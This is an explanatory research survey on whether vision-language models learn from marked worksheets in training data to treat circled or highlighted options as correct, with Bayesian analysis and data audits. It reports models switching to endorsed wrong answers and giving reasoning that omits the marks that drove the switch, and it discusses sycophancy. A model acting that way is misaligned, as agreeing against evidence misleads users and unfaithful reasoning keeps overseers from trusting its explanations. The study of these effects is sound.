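# Completed worksheets in training data and whether AI models learn that marked answers are correct

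## The claim that models learn "marked means correct"

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to read schoolwork, much of which already has answers on it. Suppose a pupil photographs a multiple-choice question on which somebody has circled B, although the right answer is D, and asks a VLM to solve it. A model that answers D on a clean copy may answer B on this one. Lim and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, found this kind of shift in several models when they filled in the bubble beside one option and coloured or highlighted its text.

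In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, a scene of coloured polygons and asked for the colour of the eight-sided one. The model correctly answered purple. When the researchers added marks endorsing "red" and changed nothing else, the model answered red, and its written reasoning never mentioned the marks. It chose the endorsed wrong option in 44 of the 50 scenes in this comparison, all of which it had solved without marks. Newer commercial models can also switch to endorsed wrong answers, but results vary. Given both wrong marks and a wrong written hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite switched in 20 of 42 polygon scenes, while GPT-6 Luna never switched in 48 recoloured photographs.

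One possible explanation is the training data. Developers train VLMs on web pages and PDFs, some of which show completed worksheets, such as exams, exercise sheets and forms that a student, teacher or publisher has filled in. If the marked option on these pages is usually right, a model might learn the rule "marked means correct" and apply it even where the mark is wrong. The rule would then be a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but fails when the setting changes.

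### How developers build and train a VLM

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design with three parts. A vision encoder turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. A projector, a much smaller network, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and produces its answer piece by piece. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, but most developers now adjust the encoder and the language model together.

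For N training examples, each with an image x, a question q and a recorded answer a, supervised training lowers the quantity

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, qᵢ).

Lowering the loss L makes the recorded answer more probable given the image and the question. L does not depend on how the model reaches that answer. If the image shows a circle around the recorded answer, a network that copies the circled letter lowers L just as well as one that solves the problem, and copying is often easier to learn. This is the main theoretical reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

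Training runs in stages. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trains only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens (word pieces, or their image equivalents). The team then trained all the parts together on about two trillion tokens from captions, web pages that mix text and images, documents, exercises and plain text, followed by 100 billion more from very long material. In post-training, which follows this pretraining, the team fine-tuned the model on about 1.2 million examples of requests and good replies, had it imitate a stronger model, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from StepFun, another Chinese developer, describes reinforcement learning in three parts. The model trained for 600 rounds on tasks with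 checkable answers, then for 300 on open-ended requests, scored by a model of human preferences. In the last 500 rounds, again on checkable tasks, it learned to combine many separate attempts at a problem into one answer. Some newer systems introduce images even earlier in training. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) cites Kimi K3, whose developers trained the vision encoder from scratch on the same next-token task as the language model.

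Web crawls bring some school material into training data, and developers also collect exercises deliberately. The Qwen team took three million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and separately collected more than 60 million school and undergraduate exercises. StepFun collected about 15 million education samples, including real exam images and material from workbooks.

These figures do not count marks, however. An exercise can enter training as an unmarked image with the answer in the accompanying text, which leaves no mark to copy. Many scanned pages are used for transcription practice, where the model learns to reproduce the page's text rather than answer its questions. Transcribing a completed worksheet gives a model practice in reading ticks, but little or none in inferring answers from them. The most relevant pages for the hypothesis are those where the image shows the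 mark and the text to be predicted states the answer.

### What a mark on a page means

Here, a mark is any visible sign that singles out an answer, such as a filled bubble, a circle, a tick, a highlight or coloured text. Its meaning depends on who made it. A student circles the answer they chose, so the circled answer is right only as often as the student is. A teacher ticks right answers and crosses wrong ones, and both marks are equally conspicuous. In a printed answer key, the question writer marks the correct option, so errors should be rare. A reader's highlight is harder to interpret because it may pick out the answer or just a phrase worth remembering.

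*Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) uses a dataset of 61 anonymised exams with 3,141 answer positions. For each position, the dataset separately records the student's answer, the reference letter and whether the student got the points. Only the student's answer has to be on the page. A model trained on the page alone cannot tell from the handwriting which answers earned points.

Other marks have nothing to do with answers. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) uses questions such as whether a pillow in a red box or a desk in a blue box is closer to the camera. The boxes only show which two objects to compare. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also distinguish marks that help a model find a region from marks that suggest a choice. A model trained on both kinds has to use context to tell them apart.

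Mark reliability, r, is the share of marked questions in a dataset for which the marked option is correct. Suppose four fifths of the marked questions come from students who are right 70% of the time, and one fifth come from flawless answer keys. Then r = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. A model that can distinguish printed keys from students' pencil marks can learn a separate rule for each instead of relying on this average.

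The model also has to read the mark correctly. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (2025), a study of checkboxes in documents, found strong models attaching a tick to the wrong label, or listing every option when only one was ticked. Such misreadings weaken the link between marks and answers during training, so the reliability that a model effectively learns from may be lower than the r on the page.

### The chain of four links

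The hypothesis is really four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Frequency: pages with marked answers are common enough in the training data to affect what a model learns.
2. Reliability: the marks on those pages usually fall on correct answers.
3. Generalisation: training turns this regularity into a general habit of treating marked options as correct, well beyond the kinds of page it came from.
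4. Expression: the habit still operates when a mark is wrong, and pulls the model away from an answer it would otherwise get right.

Generalisation seems the most demanding of the four, since a model could learn that bold letters in a printed key are right without applying this to circled answers on a photographed worksheet. Expression is the easiest to test because it requires only a set of images and a finished model, but a positive result gives little evidence about the other three. The polygon example shows that a model followed wrong marks, but not where the tendency came from.

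Balasubramanian and colleagues found significant shifts towards biasing cues even when the prompt contained no examples to imitate, so the models must have learned at least some of the tendency in training. The researchers say it could come from pretraining or post-training, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

The nearest published conjecture about the data concerns a format from Lim and Lee's experiment that imitated an ordinary web page, with black text on a light background and a light blue highlight on one option. Outside the preprint, Lim and Lee suggested that this format will "likely appear frequently in the screen-scraped datasets" that developers use to train VLMs, but they gave no count. Their conjecture is also only about how often the format appears, not whether the highlighted option is correct. A blue highlight on a web form often shows what a visitor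 has selected, which may or may not be correct.

### Four rival explanations

A model could follow a wrong mark for reasons unrelated to worksheets. Four are plausible enough to need ruling out, and more than one may apply to the same model.

On the information account, the model treats the mark as evidence from the user, which can be reasonable. If the model can't otherwise tell which of four options is right, following a circle drawn by a student who is right 70% of the time is much better than a one-in-four guess. Researchers can test this account by telling the model that the circles come from a student who failed the exam, or that somebody placed them at random. A model that weighs evidence should then discount the circles, whereas one with a fixed habit would still follow them. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried something close to this with a written hint, which they attributed to an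 earlier annotator who might be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still chose the endorsed wrong answer in 43 of 49 scenes, as often as with the plain hint, but its reasoning failed to mention the hint in only 5 of those scenes, down from 39. The result counts against careful weighing of evidence in this one small model, but because the hint was in words, it isn't evidence for a habit learned from marks either.

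The attention account is simpler: a mark makes one option stand out, and the model drifts towards whatever stands out. Lim and Lee tested emphasis that doesn't mark an option as correct by doubling the option's font size and leaving its bubble empty. GPT-4o-mini shifted towards the larger text as well. This supports the attention account, although large or bold type sometimes indicates the answer on real pages. A heavy red cross through an option would be a cleaner test. If models have learned what marks mean from corrected schoolwork, the cross should push them away from that option, whereas it should draw them towards it if only attention matters.

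Post-training may also teach models to accept marked answers, by making them sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated view against the evidence or the model's own earlier answer. *SycoPhantasy* (2026), summarising earlier work on text models, attributes it to training on human preferences, because raters favour agreeable replies. On this account, the model takes the circle for the user's opinion and agrees with it. The standard tests of sycophancy involve more open pressure. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), for instance, the model judges whether an image shows something morally wrong, the user disagrees, and a reversal counts as sycophantic. A circle on a worksheet doesn't dispute anything the model has said, and someone other than the user may have drawn it.

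The agreement account predicts that mark-following is weak after pretraining and grows during preference training, while the worksheet hypothesis predicts that it is already present in the pretrained model. A developer who keeps the intermediate versions of a model could check these predictions. The change during preference training would be the most useful evidence, because fine-tuning data can also contain marked exercises, so a rise during fine-tuning would fit either explanation.

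The last rival explanation, the expectation account, is that the model expects whatever it sees to be correct, whether or not it is marked. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, found that 11 VLMs described students' handwritten maths less accurately when it contained errors. In the four models they examined more closely, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of work with errors matched what students with correct solutions had done. The researchers suggest that models assume by default that work is free of errors, perhaps because developers train them mostly on correct mathematics. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a handwriting benchmark, lists correcting students' mistakes among the failures that overall transcription scores can hide.

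Asking a model which option is circled and which is correct in the same image helps distinguish a learned habit of "marked means correct" from an expectation that the student answered correctly. Suppose B is circled on a worksheet, but the correct answer is D. A model with the habit should answer B to both questions. A model that expects the student to be right, and solves the problem itself, may report that D is circled. But a model with that expectation can also answer B to both questions if it treats the page as correct. The test therefore needs a second part with wrong content and no marks, such as a faulty worked solution. If a model accepts those errors just as readily, its problem is not limited to marks.

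All of these tests use finished models, and none varies the training data. A direct experiment would train several copies of a model on the same pages, changing only which options are marked. In one version the marks would nearly always be on the correct option, and in another they would be placed at random. If the hypothesis is right, the first model should follow wrong marks more often than the second. The information, attention and agreement accounts give no reason to expect a difference. The expectation account might, because random marks also make the pages less correct overall. Unmarked errors would again help distinguish this account from the hypothesis. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this experiment on worksheet pages or tested the whole chain in any other way.

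## When it pays a model to follow a mark

Whether a model should follow a mark depends on how often such marks are right and how sure the model already is of its own answer. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

### How far a mark should move a belief

Take a question with K options, and let pᵢ be the probability a model gives option i before it takes any mark into account. Somebody has marked option m. Suppose marks fall on the correct option with probability r, the mark reliability, and otherwise on one of the K − 1 wrong options at random. If m is correct, the chance of finding the mark there is r. If another option is correct, the chance is (1 − r)/(K − 1). Dividing the first chance by the second gives the factor by which the mark multiplies the odds of m:

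new odds of m = pₘ/(1 − pₘ) × r(K − 1)/(1 − r).

With four options and r = 0.25, the factor is 1, so a mark placed at random changes nothing. If r is below 0.25, the mark counts against the option.

On the pupil's worksheet, somebody has circled B, but the right answer is D. If the model initially gives D a probability of 0.85 and each other option 0.05, then at r = 0.80 the factor is 12, which raises B to about 0.39 and lowers D to about 0.55. D is still the most probable answer. At r = 0.95 the factor is 57, and B becomes the most probable answer at about 0.75. B and D are equally probable at r = 0.85, where the factor is 17, the same as the ratio of 0.85 to 0.05.

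The more confident a model is in its own answer, the more reliable a mark must be to justify switching. A model that gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.97 and each of three other options 0.01 should switch to a marked alternative only if such marks are right more than 97% of the time. That is a demanding standard for marks of unknown origin, like those that changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from purple to red.

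### Where the reliability comes from

The mix of pages in the training data can determine whether the model should switch answers. Suppose half the pages are answer keys, which are always right, half are student work that is right 70% of the time, and every page has the same number of questions. Then r = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, the threshold in the example. If keys made up a third of the pages, r would be 0.80 and the model should keep its answer. If they made up five sixths, r would be 0.95 and it should switch. These shares are hypothetical.

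This table shows how a model that can tell the pages apart should respond to each kind of mark, given the same starting beliefs.

| Mark on B | r | Factor | B, from 0.05 | D, from 0.85 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's circle | 0.70 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.65 | D |
| Unknown, half keys and half students | 0.85 | 17 | 0.47 | 0.47 | tie |
| Flawless answer key | 1 | unlimited | 1 | 0 | B |
| Teacher's cross, always on a wrong option | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | D |

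The mixture matters most when it changes between training and use. A model trained on a corpus rich in printed keys could learn that marks are right 95% of the time, while the photographs users send it mostly show students' work. In the example, that model would switch from D to B. If its original beliefs were well calibrated, it would be right on 27% of questions like this one, compared with 65% if it had kept D.

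### Two assumptions that real worksheets break

The formula assumes that the mark is independent of the model's own evidence once the correct answer is fixed. This is always true of a flawless key, but it may not be true of a student's marks, because a misleading diagram can push a student and a model towards the same wrong option. The student's circle then partly repeats evidence the model has already used, so it should get less weight than the formula gives it.

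Wrong marks also cluster on particular options, because students share misconceptions. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) starts from the observation that many mathematical errors arise this way. Suppose students are right 70% of the time and 80% of their errors on a question land on one tempting option. A circle on that option multiplies its odds against the correct answer by 0.7/(0.3 × 0.8), or about 3, compared with 7 if errors were spread evenly over three wrong options. A circle on an option that attracts only a tenth of the errors multiplies that option's odds by about 23. Using marks well would therefore require knowing which mistakes are common as well as the overall error rate.

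Errors that share a pattern may also make correct answers harder to learn. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on data in which half the answers were wrong. A model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct answer to the false one in only 47% of pairs when all the errors followed one false rule, but in 79% when the errors were split between two false rules. If the text accompanying a worksheet records the students' answers as if they were correct, a model could learn a common misconception in much the same way.

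### What a sensible reader of marks would do

The formula predicts that a model should follow marks less as its own confidence rises. The closest test uses advice in words. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave them a fictitious model's answer and accuracy. With two options, the formula implies that a model should switch when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence.

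Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, switched less when it was more confident, but it still switched far too readily. When the researchers hid its first answer and the advice opposed that answer, it switched half the time at a confidence of 0.77 for advice that was 50% accurate, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%, whereas the formula gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The model therefore often changed answers it was about three-quarters sure of when the advice was no better than a coin toss. Showing the model its first answer cut switching from 85% to 39% on average. A VLM seeing a marked worksheet for the first time has no earlier answer to look at, so the condition with the hidden answer is probably the better comparison.

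In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models counted the objects in an image after the prompt had overstated their number. Here too, the models tended to follow the prompt more when their own count was uncertain, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 in Janus-Pro to only 0.1 in LLaVA-OneVision.

Taking logarithms turns the formula's multiplication into addition, so a mark of a given reliability should add the same amount to the log-odds whatever the model believed before. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, found a similar pattern in a related conflict, where an image contradicts what the model expects, such as an eagle on a pirate's shoulder instead of a parrot. Across eleven open VLMs, a clearer image and a weaker expectation each made the model more likely to report what the image showed, and the two effects mostly added up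 in log-odds. Together, though, they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in held-out cases. An additive rule can therefore describe a model's average tendency but predict individual answers poorly.

A good learner should also treat keys, students' circles and teachers' crosses differently. There is evidence that training can teach such distinctions. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model on definitions that linked made-up names to famous people. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used for true definitions and the other for false ones. When the researchers trained the model on new definitions, it absorbed more from those with the reliable string, and the difference grew as the strings became better guides to the truth. The strings had no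 prior meaning, so the model must have learned their reliability from the data. A model could learn in the same way how reliable printed type or red pen is on a worksheet.

Models can recognize that one source is more reliable than another and still make little use of the difference. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models numerical questions and then attributed a wrong or right figure to a news site. The more reliable of two sites shifted the answer further only 51% to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet when one prompt had the models rate the sites first, their ratings correlated moderately with expert scores (0.41). Models did better when they were shown evidence of reliability. In Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), six models saw the records of two river forecasters, one right in 18 weeks out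 of 20 and the other in 10. On new forecasts, they gave the better forecaster's claims 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence out of 100. A worksheet seldom comes with its owner's past scores, so a model trained on it usually lacks this kind of evidence.

### Telling inference from a shortcut

Following marks is a shortcut if the model follows them all alike, regardless of who made them or how sure it is of its own answer. Researchers usually look for shortcuts where two features disagree, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) includes such conflicts in its formal definition. With marks, the conflict occurs in images where the marked option is wrong. But an ideal reader would follow some wrong marks too. In the worked example with r = 0.95, switching to B is the best choice available, yet B is wrong one time in four, so a single wrong answer is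 weak evidence of a shortcut. The better test is whether the model moves further toward the marked option than its confidence in its own answer and the mark's reliability justify.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, made this kind of comparison for opinions. They asked models for the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule and checked whether the final probability followed from them. They also presented the same opinion as a third party's and as the user's. In GPT-4o-mini, about 0.32 of the total shift of 0.40 in log-odds already appeared when the opinion was a third party's. In the small Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the shift came from the user's endorsement. The same design would suit worksheets, with the same circle described as another pupil's in one prompt and as the user's in the next. A model that shifted only for the user's circle would look sycophantic, while one that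 shifted equally for both could be weighing evidence or following a habit.

VLMs can also learn a reasonable rule about appearances and then apply it too strongly. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same news articles under different newspaper names. Its credibility judgments had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings across eight outlets. But it still judged a respected outlet credible when the article was full of warning signs. A model could similarly learn to trust marks because they are mostly correct in its training data, and then trust one that is wrong.

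### Why networks prefer the easy feature

Unlike a good reasoner, a neural network can rely on a feature more than its reliability warrants because the feature is easy to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability*. Predictivity is how well the feature predicts the label, meaning the answer recorded in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

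Predictivity is close to mark reliability, but the two can differ because the recorded answer may be wrong. If the text beside a worksheet repeats whatever the student circled, the circle predicts the text every time, even if the student is right only 70% of the time. A model trained on such pages could treat marks as more reliable than they are.

Hermann and colleagues generated data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most as predictive. They made the shortcut more available by giving it a larger numerical scale, trained networks on the data, and compared each network's use of the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier, which also uses it to some extent. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even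 though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut, and linear ones, which can only add up weighted inputs, were almost unbiased.

The same happened with images. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, was trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. With photographs of birds, it relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the model better at recognising birds in unusual settings.

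A feature's availability can vary. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the correct label increased. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing a network's activation function, the simple non-linear step between layers, can steer the network towards one feature or another.

Paren (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Sometimes less is more*, using small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each feature was a parity, meaning whether certain positions in a string held an odd number of 1s, and the network had to discover which positions mattered. Longer strings made the feature less available. With only two features and at least 80,000 examples, the networks learned to use the better one. With five easy features that were each right 60% of the time and one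 hard feature that was always right, they often failed to learn the hard one. More data helps, but it does not guarantee that a network will learn a hard, perfect rule when easy, imperfect ones are present.

### How far the analogy reaches

A bold circle should be highly available because it contrasts with the page, covers more of it than the letter inside, and looks much the same in algebra and in history. Once the model has found the circle, it only has to copy the letter. A faint pencil tick may be less available. Vankadaru and DuTell found that some models shrink images so much on input that blur added to the full-size picture mostly disappears. Thin marks could disappear too, which would make them unavailable to the model.

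The analogy with a text-generating model is imperfect, however. Hermann and colleagues' classifiers learned one task with two possible labels, and both features were present in every example. A VLM sees marks on only some pages and must also answer unmarked questions, so training also rewards it for learning to solve them. Training still rewards copying, because the rule "copy the mark if there is one, otherwise solve the problem" fits both kinds of page. But the instruction can also tell the model whether to transcribe a page or answer its questions, so the model could learn to copy marks when transcribing and solve the problems when answering.

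A VLM also starts from a language model that may already be able to answer the question. This makes the question easier to solve without the mark, so the model may gain little from learning to follow it. In a robotics experiment, Xie and Alanwar (2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*) added a visual tag identifying the robot's task to every training frame during fine-tuning. The model never learned to use the tag, because the written instruction already let it fit the data. By the same reasoning, marks would influence training most when they appear on questions the model cannot yet solve, and may have no effect on questions it can solve easily.

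## What audits show about exams and answer keys in training data

Nobody appears to have published a value of r for real training data. Researchers have counted related things, such as how often web images contain text and how many exams a keyword search of the web finds. Most of these counts measure how common relevant pages are, and few measure whether the marks are right.

### Text inside web images

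The largest count covers LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion web images with captions. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-spotting model, DeepSolo, on 1.985 billion of the images and found text in 54.6% of them. About 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the detected text, or 30.5% when the researchers allowed for small spelling differences, since text spotters often misread letters. In a third of all the images, at least one caption word matched exactly.

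Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand while designing the data filter in *T-MARS*. In 20.7% of the pairs, text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19.1%, the text and the picture both matched, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". A further 9.8% contained unrelated text, such as the name of a website. In total, about half the images contained text, which is close to the machine count. With a sample of 500 pairs, the 20.7% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

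Both studies show that the words a model must predict are often printed in the image, so the model can predict them by copying. A model can copy a book's title straight from the cover, but to copy the answer to a multiple-choice question, it must use the mark to choose among several printed options. Suppose a web image shows a worksheet headed "Fractions, Grade 4" with option C circled, and its caption is "Fractions worksheet grade 4 with answers". Either study would count this as matching text, although the circle doesn't help predict the caption. Either would also count a caption that gave the circled answer, so the percentages can't show how often a mark helps predict the text.

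DeepSolo is also poorly suited to finding exams. Lin and colleagues found that it performed poorly on images with more than 100 words, which make up about 2% of the collection. A full exam page can easily have more than 100 words. Even on pages with fewer words, DeepSolo would miss circles and highlights because it detects only characters.

LAION's makers kept only image-text pairs that scored above 0.28 on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image and a text match. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text in images, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas where other images had text lowered it only to 0.326. The threshold therefore favours images whose text repeats the caption, and a worksheet with a clear title would probably pass easily. This filtering could have made worksheets more or less common in LAION than on the web.

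In one audit of medical test questions, text in the images rarely gave away the answer. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of multiple-choice questions with images, 7,706 questions in all. With GPT-5.4 as the main judge, it found 4,122 cases with visible text. The text overlapped with the correct answer in 172 of these, and gave the answer away or strongly hinted at it in 65, or 1.6% of the cases with text. The audit also found 4,970 manual markings or overlays across 13,940 images, but an arrow on an X-ray usually points to a finding rather than an answer option.

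The 1.6% figure comes from test sets, whose makers have good reason to keep answers out of the images. Answer keys are made to show answers, so the figure does not apply to worksheets on the web. It does suggest that the 54.6% figure for LAION-2B could be a very poor guide to how many images show an answer.

### What happens to a mark in a PDF

Many exams and answer keys circulate as PDFs. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built *FinePDFs* (2025) by gathering PDFs from Common Crawl's whole archive. PDFs are about 0.6% of the files in a crawl, but the team still had 1.29 billion after removing exact duplicates and corrupted files. The project page is dated January 6, 2025, but it cites a paper from December 2025, so the date must be wrong and is more likely January 2026.

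Scanned files have to go through optical character recognition (OCR), in which a model transcribes a picture of the page. To find the scans, the team labelled 1,620 files by hand and trained a classifier. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed scans and false alarms, was 0.71 out of a maximum of 1. They then set it to catch as many scans as their budget allowed. The classifier sent 368.8 million files, or 29%, to OCR and the other 918.5 million to a cheaper program that reads the text stored in the file. Only 14% of the hand-labelled files needed OCR, so many of the 368.8 million were probably not scans.

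Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues (*CCpdf*, 2023) built a smaller collection of 1.1 million PDFs, with 14.5 million pages in 11 languages, from the May 2022 crawl. They checked 967 files by hand and found that 18.1% were scans, 33.2% were created on a computer but still needed OCR, and 48.7% did not need OCR. They took at most three files per website in each language, and only one in English, so large sites have little weight in the sample. They warn that the figures can hardly be generalised to the whole internet.

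The share of scans matters because answers that students circle in pencil usually reach the web through a scanner or camera, while a publisher can export an answer key from a word processor. Neither project counted exams. Hugging Face listed the biggest sources of its PDFs, which include file-hosting services, government sites, scientific publishers and a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records. The hosting services could hold school worksheets, but a list of web addresses would not show them. The team also scored documents for educational value, but those scores don't identify exams or worksheets, because a textbook chapter with no exercises can also score well.

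Even if these collections contain many marked answers, most of the marks disappear when a developer converts the pages to plain text. For example, if a PDF asks for the largest planet, offers Mars, Venus, Jupiter and Earth as options A to D, and has a red circle around C, the plain text would probably include the question and the options but not the circle.

1. The file stores the page as drawing commands. One command places the letters of "Jupiter" at a certain position, and another draws a red curve around the C.
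2. The conversion program collects the letters and works out their order from their positions. It skips the curve, which is not a letter.
3. If the author had coloured the answer red instead of circling it, the program could read the colour, but plain text has no place to store it.
4. The output lists the four planets with their letters, exactly as it would for an unmarked copy.

A scanned page is an image, so what happens to a circled answer depends on the OCR model, which may omit the circle, misread it as a letter or write a symbol for it. *Unchecked and Overlooked* found that some models answered questions about forms with a bare tick or cross instead of the label beside it, so marks can survive transcription as characters. A bubble typed as a character can also survive, as can a printed line such as "Answer: C". A text model can learn the answer from that line without learning what a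 circle means.

A model trained on page images receives the circle as well as the letters if the resolution is high enough. A developer who converts a few million PDFs to page images could therefore show a model far more marks than one who extracts only the text from a billion PDFs.

Some indirect evidence suggests that marks are scarce even in image data. *Unchecked and Overlooked* tested models on 579 questions about ticked and unticked boxes in 88 documents. In early 2025 the best model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, scored 83.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o mini scored 40.4, while people scored 97.5. The researchers argue that large-scale training has generally overlooked checkboxes, and suggest that the Qwen models did better because they had seen many forms with labelled boxes. If so, exposure to marks varies a lot between developers. But this explanation is a guess based on test scores, and the models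 also differ in other ways, including how they process fine detail.

### Exams found by keyword

Wilkening, Moured and colleagues (2024), in *ACCSAMS*, came closest to an audit of exams, although they aimed to convert past exams into a format that blind students can use. They searched eight Common Crawl releases, from mid-2022 to the end of 2023, for PDFs with "exam" or the German word "klausur" in the web address. They removed false hits using a growing list of phrases such as "exam schedule", then checked the remaining files by hand. This left 1,293 German and 900 English exams from 281 websites. Computer science was the largest subject in both languages, and most of the other exams were in the natural sciences, mathematics and economics.

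Their software treats everything under a heading with a word such as "solution" or "answer" as part of a solution, along with any block of the page that contains colour. The colour rule would be of little use if these exams often had coloured text for other reasons, which suggests that colour usually marks an answer. Examiners probably wrote the coloured solutions, in which case nearly all of them should be correct.

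This is about the closest thing to evidence on whether marks in crawled exams are reliable, and it is limited. The researchers tested how well the software found headings, paragraphs and other page elements, but they gave no accuracy figure for the colour rule, and they let users correct its mistakes. The coloured block may also be a full worked solution, with no mark on any option. The software does not handle multiple-choice questions differently from other questions.

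In a survey of 362 mathematics and computer science students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where the researchers work, 76.8% wanted solutions moved from among the questions to the end of the document. Solutions in the papers they use must therefore often sit beside the questions, so a model could receive both in a single page image.

The number of exams found does not show how common exams are. Many exams have file names like "midterm2.pdf" or "ws14.pdf", and the search covered only two words in two languages. The collection also contains only PDFs with stored text, which excludes scans of papers students filled in by hand. Wilkening and colleagues did not report how many PDFs they searched or how many of the exams had solutions.

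The 900 exams come from eight crawls, while Turski and colleagues found their 11.5 million addresses of English PDFs in a single crawl. The eight crawls together hold many more PDFs, so the ratio of the two figures, about one in 12,800, isn't even a lower bound on the share of PDFs that are exams.

### Exercises and student work collected on purpose

Developers' own reports give much larger numbers. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, describes more than 100 million school exercises and tens of millions of Chinese adult-education problems. *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from Meituan, describes 15 million image-text pairs, from school to university level, which the team turned into multiple-choice and open questions.

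The developers rewrote much of this material. The ByteDance team cleaned and reformulated its exercises. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen team translated exercises between Chinese and English and put the answers into standard formats, such as step-by-step solutions. A picture cropped from a completed worksheet could still include a circle, but neither team's published description gives a count of such marks.

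Some exam-like images probably carry no marks. For *Youtu-VL* (2026), Tencent's researchers printed text questions onto images to imitate photographed exam papers. If the images show only the question, as the description implies, they give the model practice in solving exam questions without a mark to copy.

Real student work is harder to obtain. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that few research groups can release exam scripts because they are sensitive personal material. The public collections are tiny compared with pretraining datasets. *HANS* (2026) contains 5,213 images of answers by 745 Chinese eighth-graders, and *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) has 1,334 solutions by 29 university students. *Multimodal examination answer data with expert-designed Outcome-Based Education rubrics for criterion-level assessment* (2026) has 485 exam submissions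 from four institutions. Lucy and colleagues used 2,030 images to test how VLMs describe students' maths.

Most of this is written-out work, with few options to circle. The marks are often students' own corrections, such as crossings-out and overwriting. A line through an answer usually means the student rejected it, so a model trained on such pages might learn to treat such a line as evidence against an answer.

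For *HG-Bench*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) started with 1,489,278 homework images from businesses that scan answer sheets and from users of a homework app. They selected 10,420 samples and labelled where each answer was on the page. Their annotators skipped any page with a teacher's ticks, crosses or scores, but kept pages with other red-pen marks. We can't estimate how common teachers' marks are from the number of images left out, because the team also discarded unreadable and blank pages and did not set out to label everything.

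Other researchers keep the graded pages but erase the teacher's marks. For *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025), researchers scanned 349 graded exams and used image-editing software to remove everything in red, pink or green. They could do this without erasing students' work because students were not allowed to write in those colours.

The cleaning makes sense because an AI that is supposed to grade an exam should not see the grade. But if somebody later trains a general model on the pages, the training data will include the student's answers without the clearest sign of which ones are wrong.

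### An audit that would estimate r

As of early December 2026, no published audit of an open VLM training set appears to have counted or checked marked answers. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) is a useful precedent. It searched CommonPool, an open collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, for personal information, using keywords to find candidate documents and then checking them by eye. This method finds rare pages efficiently, but the choice of keywords affects which pages turn up. An audit of marked answers would need a random sample to measure how often they occur, and could add a keyword search to gather more marked pages of a particular kind.

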